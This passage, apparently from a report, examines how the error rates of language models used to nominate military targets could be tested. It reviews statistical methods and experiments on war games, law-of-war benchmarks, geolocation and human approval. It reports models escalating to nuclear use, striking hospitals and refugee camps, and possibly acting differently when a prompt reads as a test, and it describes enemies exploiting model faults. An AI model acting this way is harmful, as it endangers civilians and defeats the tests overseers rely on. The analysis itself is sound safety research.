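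These arguments concern extreme requirements, and people have applied them too broadly. Some twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. They wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers could be trusted. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. None of these papers rules out a claim of one error in 1,000 for a language model.

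### What prior evidence adds

The test counts above don't include anything people knew about the model beforehand. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by having an assessor state how probable each possible error rate is before the test, then update those probabilities with the results. Few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, so they make up some of the details, and when a test produces no failures, those details can determine the answer.

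Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might state only a 90 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most one in 100,000. Many sets of prior probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this worst-case set is a cautious reading of the evidence and need not match what the assessor believes. After n tests without an error, the confidence that the error rate is below p is at least:

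θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the low error rate that the developer aimed for, and θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the developer achieved it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how far a self-driving car must travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

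With the same priors, supporting a claim of one error in 1,000 nominations takes about 755 error-free tests for the confident assessor and 5,200 for the doubtful one, compared with 2,995 without a prior. Prior evidence can cut the number of tests by three-quarters, but someone has to justify the 90 per cent confidence. In the car study, such confidence might come from backing up the machine learning with simpler safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, which nobody can do for a language model.

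A developer might instead cite its earlier models as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other information, the probability of success on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five earlier models all met the limit, this rule would justify about 86 per cent confidence that the sixth will too. But this assumes that a newly trained model is another attempt of the same kind, and that somebody has shown that all five met the limit in a war. Prior evidence is therefore likely to support claims about the simple software around a model more than claims about the model itself.

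### Tests that match real use

Every figure so far depends on the test cases being a random sample from the operational profile, the mix of inputs in real use. That mix can change the result a great deal. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model is right about 84 per cent of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it is right about 62 per cent of the time.

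*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds such weights into a Bayesian method. The method combines results from related types of task, weights them by how often a user needs each type, and reports a range of reliability estimates to reflect uncertainty about the prior. It assumes that the model starts each task in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. That might hold for a model that summarises one document at a time, but it would not hold for an agent that follows a suspect for a week.

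Tests that developers run to provoke failures serve a different purpose. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for faults to repair, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. A study of IBM software found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, may therefore report a hundred repairs without making the model much more reliable. Testers can use its results to help estimate an error rate only if they know how often each kind of case occurs in use and weight the results accordingly.

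No one can draw a random sample from a future war. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) discuss the same difficulty for image collections in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. They accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital alone, if its X-rays change little from year to year. Most image collections can't be treated as random samples even in this limited way, and adding more images gathered the same way does not remove the bias.

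Like the hospital, an army could run the model beside its analysts for a month without acting on the output. At 1,000 nominations a day, that would supply 30,000 cases from real use, enough in number to support a claim of one error in 10,000, but they would reflect only that month's conditions. An armed group that has lost people to air strikes may change its phones, vehicles and vocabulary, and the army may move to a region with another dialect. Engineers call such a change in the mix of inputs distribution shift. Such a shift need not make a model fail at once. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, found that the performance of image classifiers fell gradually as the images departed from those used in training. A gradual decline is less dangerous than a sudden one, but people may take longer to notice it.

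Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give a way to put distribution shift into the calculation. Since nobody can test the unforeseen cases, they assume that the system fails on all of them. If q is the share of cases outside the tested conditions, then:

overall error rate ≤ (error rate in tests) × (1 − q) + q

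Suppose a system is allowed one error in 1,000 nominations, and an assessor assumes that it fails every time in conditions the testers did not cover. If one nomination in 2,000 comes from those conditions, they use up half the allowance, and the testers need about 6,000 error-free tests instead of 2,995. If one nomination in 1,000 comes from them, they use up the whole allowance, and no amount of testing can support the claim. The assumption is harsh, but an assessor who wants to assume less needs evidence about conditions that nobody has tested. Assessors also have to rely largely on expert judgement to estimate the share of nominations that come from those conditions, and in a war that share may change within days.

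### Linked cases and doubtful answers

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 3,000 test nominations come from 60 phone networks, with 50 from each, and the model gets either all of a network's nominations right or all of them wrong. The testers have in effect run only 60 tests. If every result is correct, they can rule out error rates above about one in 20, rather than one in 1,000. Linked errors also change the harm in use, because 50 wrong nominations may occur in one afternoon even if the average error rate is the same.

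*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who wants to show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands and suspects that the tests may be linked. As tests without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes starts to look suspicious. The tests may be too easy, or the people marking them may be missing failures. The fall does not happen if the software might contain no faults at all, as a simple reactor protection system might, but nobody expects a language model to be free of faults.

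Marking the model's answers is a problem even in a short test. An analyst can check a translation against the original recording, but may have no way to establish who was in a house. Kläs and colleagues worked through an example in which a car's software must recognise stop signs. To meet its target, the software has to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a dangerous error, it has to miss fewer than 64. On the same cautious assumption, a claim that a model makes at most one wrong nomination in 1,000 cannot be supported if one in 1,000 of the answers used to mark it is wrong.

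Testers could keep only the cases in which later evidence settled the person's identity. This would make the reference answers more reliable but the sample less representative, because these cases are likely to be easier than the rest. Using a second language model to mark the answers would be cheap, but Zhao notes that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. If both models misread the same dialect, the second will mark the first's errors as correct.

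### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. For a language model, the version includes the weights, the standing instructions in its prompt, the documents it can search, the filters on its output and the method for choosing tokens. A one-line edit to the prompt might make no difference, or might change how the model treats every message that mentions a vehicle.

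*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows how much more testing such doubts can require. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles that satisfied the confident assessor, and the company then updates its software. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test. The update can need more miles than the original because the first version had strong evidence in its favour before testing began, whereas the case for the new version rests on a fairly weak belief that it is no worse.

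By the same method, a model that passed 755 tests would need about 200 more after an update if the assessor is 99 per cent sure the update did no harm, and about 1,900 more if the assessor is 80 per cent sure. These numbers are manageable if updates are few and each new set of cases comes with reliable answers, but testers would have to work continuously if the supplier changed its model every fortnight.

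Freezing the model preserves the evidence about that version, but the old test cases become less representative as the war changes. Updating the model may restore its accuracy on new material but weaken the evidence about its performance on everything else. Whoever writes the assurance case would have to set an expiry date for the test results and decide in advance which changes require a new test.

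### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Random testing estimates how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose the model misreads lorries painted in a particular pattern, and that pattern occurs on one vehicle in a million. The fault barely changes the result of a test on random vehicles. But an enemy who discovers it can paint every lorry that way, and the model will misread them all. The enemy could use this to hide its own vehicles, or to draw fire onto harmless ones by making them look like targets.

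More random tests do not help, because the opponent does not choose inputs at random. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument with its own threat analysis. The developer of a civilian product might reasonably limit the reliability claim to honest users, but deception is part of ordinary use in war, so a claim that excludes it would omit many of the cases that matter.

### Repeatability and reliability

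A developer can make a language model always produce the same output for the same input by having it choose the most probable token every time and by controlling small variations in the computation. This helps investigators reproduce an error and engineers check a repair, but it does not show how often the model is wrong.

Butler and Finelli noted that the error rate of ordinary software depends on which inputs it receives. The same is true of a generative model, even one that always gives the same output for the same input. If such a model always misreads a certain slang word, and the word appears in one message in 1,000, the model errs on one message in 1,000.

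A model that always fails on the same one in 1,000 messages would do as well in a random test as a model with a one in 1,000 chance of error on every message. Running the second model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate to about three in a million, if the runs are independent. This would not help the first model, because it would make the same mistake three times. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two.

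Repeatability also guarantees the same answer only for identical inputs. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two analysts who format the same question differently could get one right answer and one wrong answer, even if each answer is repeatable.

### Conformal prediction

Several newer methods try to get a useful guarantee from fewer tests, or a different guarantee from the same tests. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. For a model that classifies vehicles, it works as follows:

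1. The developer collects cases with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. For each case, a program scores how badly the right answer fits the model's output.
3. The developer sets a threshold that about 95 per cent of these scores fall below.
4. For each new vehicle, the program lists every label that scores below the threshold.

If the new vehicles come from the same mix as the old ones, on average at least 95 per cent of the lists will include the right label. An officer who sees "tank or tractor" can hold fire, knowing that the model cannot tell the two apart.

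A high average can hide poor results for one type of vehicle. If 90 per cent of the vehicles are lorries and 10 per cent are ambulances, the lists could include the right label for 99 per cent of the lorries but only 59 per cent of the ambulances and still average 95 per cent. Developers can set a separate threshold for each type of vehicle, but they then need enough examples of each. Stricter guarantees also need more cases. Developers need at least 999 to guarantee that the lists miss the right label no more than once in 1,000, and 99,999 for once in 100,000. With fewer cases, the lists must include every label. The method suits a fixed set of labels much better than a summary, which has no complete list of alternatives. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that the method expresses uncertainty about individual inputs, not the reliability of a system in operation.

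### Estimating rare outputs

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, so a tester can learn something about a rare output without waiting for it to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's probability of producing a particular unwanted behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest probability in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew. They extended this trend to forecast risks across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

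If this held for targeting, 1,000 test queries could give some warning about the next million, but the warning would be a forecast from a trend that might not continue. The tester also has to recognise the unwanted behaviour from the output. That is harder with a wrong nomination than with instructions for making a poison, because a wrong nomination may read exactly like a right one.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through five stages, the final probability is one in 100,000. No single stage requires a huge sample. The paper applied this method to the numbers inside the model just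 before it chooses a token, and estimated how often a given token would have the highest score.

The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers and an input mix the researchers specified. The method also relies on an approximate description of the model's internal numbers, so its estimates can be biased. An older technique tended to overestimate the rarest events, and it performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor probably would. Even an exact answer would give the probability of a token such as "hostile", which is an error only when the vehicle is harmless.

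### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For an image classifier, the usual property is that no small change to a particular image alters its label. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that classical verification methods give a yes or no answer but scale poorly to larger models and inputs. They prefer to estimate what proportion of small changes cause an error and to combine this with the operational profile. This approach lacks the certainty of proof and again requires knowing the mix of inputs.

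A faster method of proof would not solve the whole problem for a language model. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Nobody has a formal description of "this summary does not mislead the analyst" or "this person is a combatant". A proof that small changes to an image never alter its label would still hold if the label were wrong.

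Proof is more promising for simple software that checks the model's output. Engineers can write an exact rule, such as "reject every nomination within 500 metres of a listed hospital", and could prove that a short program applies it to every pair of coordinates. The proof would not cover a hospital missing from the list or a nomination with the wrong coordinates.

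## Experiments on how often the models err

In the running example, a model may get at most one nomination in 1,000 wrong, and even that limit assumes that other protections stop 99 of every 100 errors. To compare a real model with this limit, testers need cases with known answers. The best-known military experiments on language models put a model in charge of a country during a crisis and record what it does, but they have no known answers to check its choices against.

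### Crisis simulations

Later experiments followed the design of Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had language models play eight invented nations and scored how far each one escalated. According to a summary of the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The paper also cites a war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

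Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and gave a confidence level.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

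Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

King's College London, where Payne teaches, reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent, which is 20 and 16 of the 21 games. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed the play a great deal. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, which a tester who ran only open-ended games would have missed.

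These results are relevant to unintended escalation, but they are not error rates, because nobody can say which moves in an invented crisis were right. Every game also produced a winner, which may give a player less reason to back down than a real leader has.

A model may also respond to signs that the crisis is not real. Payne's prompts describe countries with names like "State Beta", and a model could treat them as a strategy game. The simulations overstate the danger if models take more risks in what reads like a game, but other experiments understate it if models are more careful when a prompt reads like a safety test. A tester cannot tell which is happening from the answers alone. One check would be to mix test cases into real work in the same format, but an army would have to do this with its own material.

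### Asking the same question twice

If a model's choice in a crisis reflects a stable tendency, it should stay the same when the prompt is rerun or reworded. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They let models answer in their own words and scored how much pairs of answers differed. Rewording the prompt changed the decisions, and so did rerunning it unchanged.

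Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test on newer models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On about a third of the escalation prompts, no answer appeared more than three times.

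Some of this variation arose because the test let the models pick their words partly at random and showed them the options in a new order each time. A developer can remove most of the randomness, but some variation may remain. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o for a non-military task, sorting 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke turned off random word choice and ran the same prompt five times. On average, two runs still differed on 2.78 per cent of the questions.

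Disagreement like this gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If each question has one right label, at least one of two runs that disagree must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 2.78 per cent means an average error rate of at least 1.39 per cent. An army could apply the same reasoning to nominations whose correct labels it will never learn, and reject a model whose runs disagree too often.

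It could not approve a model this way. GPT-4o's labels differed from those of human coders on about 30 per cent of Yorke's questions, more than twenty times the minimum. Yorke also compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the same model, such as with and without worked examples. The set-ups had similar accuracy, but they disagreed with one another on 24.3 per cent of the questions. On another 191 questions, about 16 per cent, all eight agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen.

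### Tests against the law of war

Legal rules provide something closer to a right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the Rivera simulation to count attacks on civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were each tested in 30 simulations, controlling six nations for 14 turns in each. On each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Depending on the model, between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent of the simulations included at least one such strike.

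With six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns, a simulation has 252 actions. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, or about one in 280 actions, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47, or about one in 73. These figures do not measure misidentification, because the menu named each target and a model that bombed a refugee camp had selected an option labelled as one. Better intelligence would not prevent such strikes, but a simple rule that blocks listed sites might.

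*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them write battle plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Specialists in military law drew up checklists for grading the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, respecting 92.0 per cent of the legal constraints, or 94.5 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. The larger models failed mostly on difficult cases, such as whether the expected civilian harm was out of proportion to the military gain. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 31 to 38.5 per cent, and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Compressing one of these models to save memory cut its score from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A force that puts a compressed model on a vehicle or drone therefore cannot rely on tests of the full version.

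Contradictory intelligence sharply lowered the score of even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and 0.48 when they instead replaced 40 per cent with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. The models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the other, rather than advise caution. This finding probably matters more for targeting than the legal scores do, since conflicting reports are normal in war.

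The exact percentages for legal violations are less reliable. Three language models graded by majority vote, and all three were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, the two best graders each agreed with human experts on 25. A grader that is wrong about 7 per cent of the time cannot measure a violation rate of 8 per cent with much precision.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. It tested 21 models, mostly older or smaller ones, and the best two averaged 95.4 per cent. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The correct option restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive. A model can answer correctly by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive in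 a particular attack. Even a perfect score on all 519 questions could only rule out error rates above about one in 170.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, but Claude broke the law less often when it did answer. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) gives strong reason not to count refusals as protection in an assurance case.

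### Finding people, places and vehicles

The prompts in the legal tests supply the facts, but a model that nominates targets has to establish them itself. A few experiments measure skills of this kind against known answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test of whether models can tell where someone took a photograph. The company used 6,000 public photos with hidden location tags, and the models had no search tools. Its Claude Mythos Preview did best, with a median error of 37 km. The top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 km on a similar task. However, the model placed only 23.7 per cent of the photos within 1 km of the true location. An analyst could use its answers to narrow a search, but nobody could safely use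 them to choose a building to attack.

In a second test, models used a week of someone's Twitter posts to work out where that person lived. The best median error among 1,697 users was 20.1 km. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km of home, but Anthropic regards 23 of these successes as mostly luck. In one failure, a user had written a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname. Two models searched family records for the name, found the right metropolitan area for the family, and placed the user 87 to 95 km from home. This wrong answer could look reasonable to an officer reviewing it, because every step relied on a real document.

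Anthropic also tested whether models could link accounts that belong to the same person. It used 200 sets of simulated social media posts, so the results are better for ranking models than for predicting their accuracy on real posts. The speed results are more informative. Claude Mythos Preview analysed a typical set of 37,000 words in about 11 minutes, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read it. Checking such work thoroughly uses up most of the time the model saved. Anthropic notes that none of these tests covers finding a precise position on a battlefield in near real time.

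Vehicle recognition is easier to score. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a model that reads images and text to answer detailed questions about military vehicles in radar images, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy. But the training and test material came from the same public collection, so the figure measures performance on familiar types of image. An enemy that adds armour or camouflage to its vehicles changes how they appear in such images.

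*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on models that analyse public sources and cyber attacks. In one system's reports, 96 per cent of the citations were accurate. Another evaluation found that models could draft structured reports, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept when asked to identify who was behind a complex attack. Identifying an attacker resembles target identification more closely than drafting a report does.

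The US Air Force has compared people with AI planning tools, some of which may not have been language models. Nellis Air Force Base reports that in an experiment called DASH 3, the best tool took under a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2025), a news site, quotes an official who described the errors in the previous experiment, DASH 2, as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather.

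### Comparison with one in 1,000

| Task | Best result | Failures per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about vehicles in radar images | 98% | 20 | Ramirez |
| Produce a viable military plan | 97% | 30 | Nellis Air Force Base |
| Cite sources accurately in an intelligence report | 96% | 40 | *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* |
| Choose the correct rule of war or ethics | 95.4% | 46 | Johns and colleagues |
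| Respect legal constraints in a battle plan | 94.5% | 55 | Li and colleagues |
| Locate a photo within 1 km | 23.7% | 763 | Anthropic |

Even the best of these results, 20 errors per 1,000, is 20 times the limit of one failure per 1,000. At that rate, a model that makes 100,000 nominations gets 2,000 of them wrong. The other protections would have to stop 1,999 of these to keep wrongful strikes down to one. If they stopped 99 in 100, as the example assumes, there would be 20 wrongful strikes.

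None of these tasks is the same as nominating a target, so the error rate for nominations could be higher or lower. A wrong citation may not affect the conclusion, and a model could be more accurate on a narrow task with good data. But a nomination usually rests on several facts. If a report has ten citations and each is accurate 96 per cent of the time, about a third of such reports contain at least one bad citation, assuming the errors are independent. Some of the models are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better, but going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy would still leave ten times too many errors.

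### Cummings's argument for a prohibition

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings concludes that no one should use generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Cummings is an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. The proposed ban covers targeting and assistive tools, so it would apply to a model that nominates targets for human approval.

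Cummings starts by distinguishing four levels of reasoning that weapon decisions demand. A drone needs skills to stay in balanced flight and rules to stay inside its assigned area, and existing automation provides both reliably. It needs knowledge to make a plan when no rule fits, and expertise when most of the relevant facts are unknown. In 1991, for example, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English saying it made baby milk. US officials called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute this. To decide whether to attack, a commander had to consider what the plant had made before, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

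Cummings then argues that generative AI cannot reason at the upper two levels. In the studies the paper cites, GPT-4 produced successful plans in about 12 per cent of attempts without substantial human help, and found correct routes in 10 to 15 per cent. Hallucinations add further uncertainty, and the paper gives rates of 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58 per cent in legal analysis, and 33 to 79 per cent for newer OpenAI models. In one study, 27.6 per cent of news summaries contained hallucinations even though the model could search documents.

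Cummings considers both the likelihood and the consequences of failure to be extreme when generative AI is used in weapons. Cummings argues that human supervision would not reduce the risk enough because operators under time pressure cannot sort through so much false information. Generative AI is also a young technology. It reached the market after about six years of development, none of it military, whereas military drones were developed for 30 years before they were first deployed.

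Cummings sets two conditions for moving forward. The first is a national research programme that produces reliable ways to predict when a hallucination is likely and how serious it will be. The second is a new science of testing and certification, including physical ranges for testing systems under controlled real-world conditions. Cummings partly accepts the objection that limits slow innovation, because neural networks probably cannot mature without exposure to the real world. The test ranges are meant to provide that exposure away from the battlefield.

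Khlaaf similarly argues that disputes over human oversight and companies' red lines distract from the inaccuracy of the technology itself. Khlaaf says generative AI is often 50 per cent accurate. A single figure like this means little unless the task is specified, because the results in the table range from 23.7 to 98 per cent.

### What has changed since GPT-4

Much of the evidence about reasoning is now out of date. Cummings writes that generative AI struggles to complete mathematical problems, but leading models now prove results that mathematicians had left open. Spatial ability has also improved. In simulations by Anthropic, its Claude Opus 5 model wrote guidance software that steered a drone into a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches. But none of the models tested could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, which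 are conditions an enemy would try to create.

The hallucination rates come from tasks such as writing scientific references and legal analysis, so they would not measure a targeting model's error rate even if they were current. Cummings also treats neural networks as unpredictable because the same input can produce different outputs, but a model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unreliable.

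These changes do not remove the need to predict errors. Cummings accepts that nobody will eliminate hallucinations and asks for knowledge of the conditions that make them more likely. If shadows in tunnels cause a car to detect objects that are not there, the car can brighten its headlights. Similarly, if a targeting model's errors were known to cluster in one dialect, or wherever reports conflict, users could keep the model away from those cases. The drop that Li and colleagues measured under contradictory intelligence is a small start, because it identifies a dangerous condition but not which plans are wrong.

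On this reading, Cummings asks for roughly what an assurance case needs anyway, an error rate for each kind of input the model will receive. On a stricter reading, someone would have to predict each individual hallucination, but engineers can't predict each individual failure of even a single valve.

The argument is less convincing on why a ban should cover only generative models. Its best evidence from real use concerns self-driving cars, whose vision systems are mostly not generative, and Cummings wants the same research into prediction for all neural networks. If unpredictable false detections justify a ban, it should also cover ordinary image recognition in weapons.

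In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) takes up this wider question and prefers rigorous governance and testing to outright bans, because the AI in a weapon can be the same AI that runs a smart home device or plans an airliner's route. The change from the earlier paper is smaller than it first appears. Cummings still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, and the ban proposed in the earlier paper would end once prediction and testing were good enough. In the later paper, Cummings asks governments to build that testing.

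Its crash data suggest that every experiment described above may miss errors that appear only in use. In California in 2023, possible false detections accounted for about half of the self-driving car crashes that Cummings analysed, often because a car braked for an obstacle that did not exist and another car hit it from behind. Unexpected actions by other people accounted for 33 per cent, missed objects for 10 per cent and bad planning for 7 per cent. Designers had anticipated only the last two categories, which made up 17 per cent of the crashes, and the other problems emerged after the cars were on public roads.

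Cummings concludes that simulation alone will not reveal how AI weapons fail, and urges the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop shared testing protocols and physical ranges. On a range, testers could use real vehicles, bad weather, decoys and jammed sensors, and they would know the right answer in every case. It would be much harder to stage a town where fighters and civilians use the same phones, roads and houses.

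## Experiments on whether human approval catches the errors

In the running example, a model that errs only once in 1,000 nominations still makes 100 wrong ones over the campaign, and the officer who approves each target is usually expected to stop the 99 that must be caught. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not accept claims that an industrial operator fails less than once in 100 times, so the example already assumes the best human performance that HSE accepts. Experiments on people who take advice from machines give some idea of how realistic that assumption is.

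Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Some also study algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. Ten test rounds followed, most of which had three steps:

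1. The respondent had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, gave an identification that was right or wrong at random.
3. The respondent kept the first answer or changed it.

Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those who knew a little more 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, so these figures probably overstate how readily a trained observer would switch.

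For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it.

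The cadets' rate is still eight times what the running example allows, and it leaves out some of the errors that an approver would let through, because it counts only cadets who changed their answer. It misses cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. This probably happened often, since cadets got 23 per cent of the practice rounds wrong.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the advice was no more accurate. They also cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when software is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for an assurance case because good test results for the model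 may make its approvers less careful.

### When people cannot check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people and then with another 423. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and a symbol on each image marked it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that had said it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random.

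When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's human manner mattered little, since participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of the answers that a machine disagreed with when it showed its verdict in a text box.

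Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification, but the contrast with the cadets is still useful. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a brief image, and those who were least sure gave way most. An officer who sees a model's summary but not its source material is closer to Holbrook's participants.

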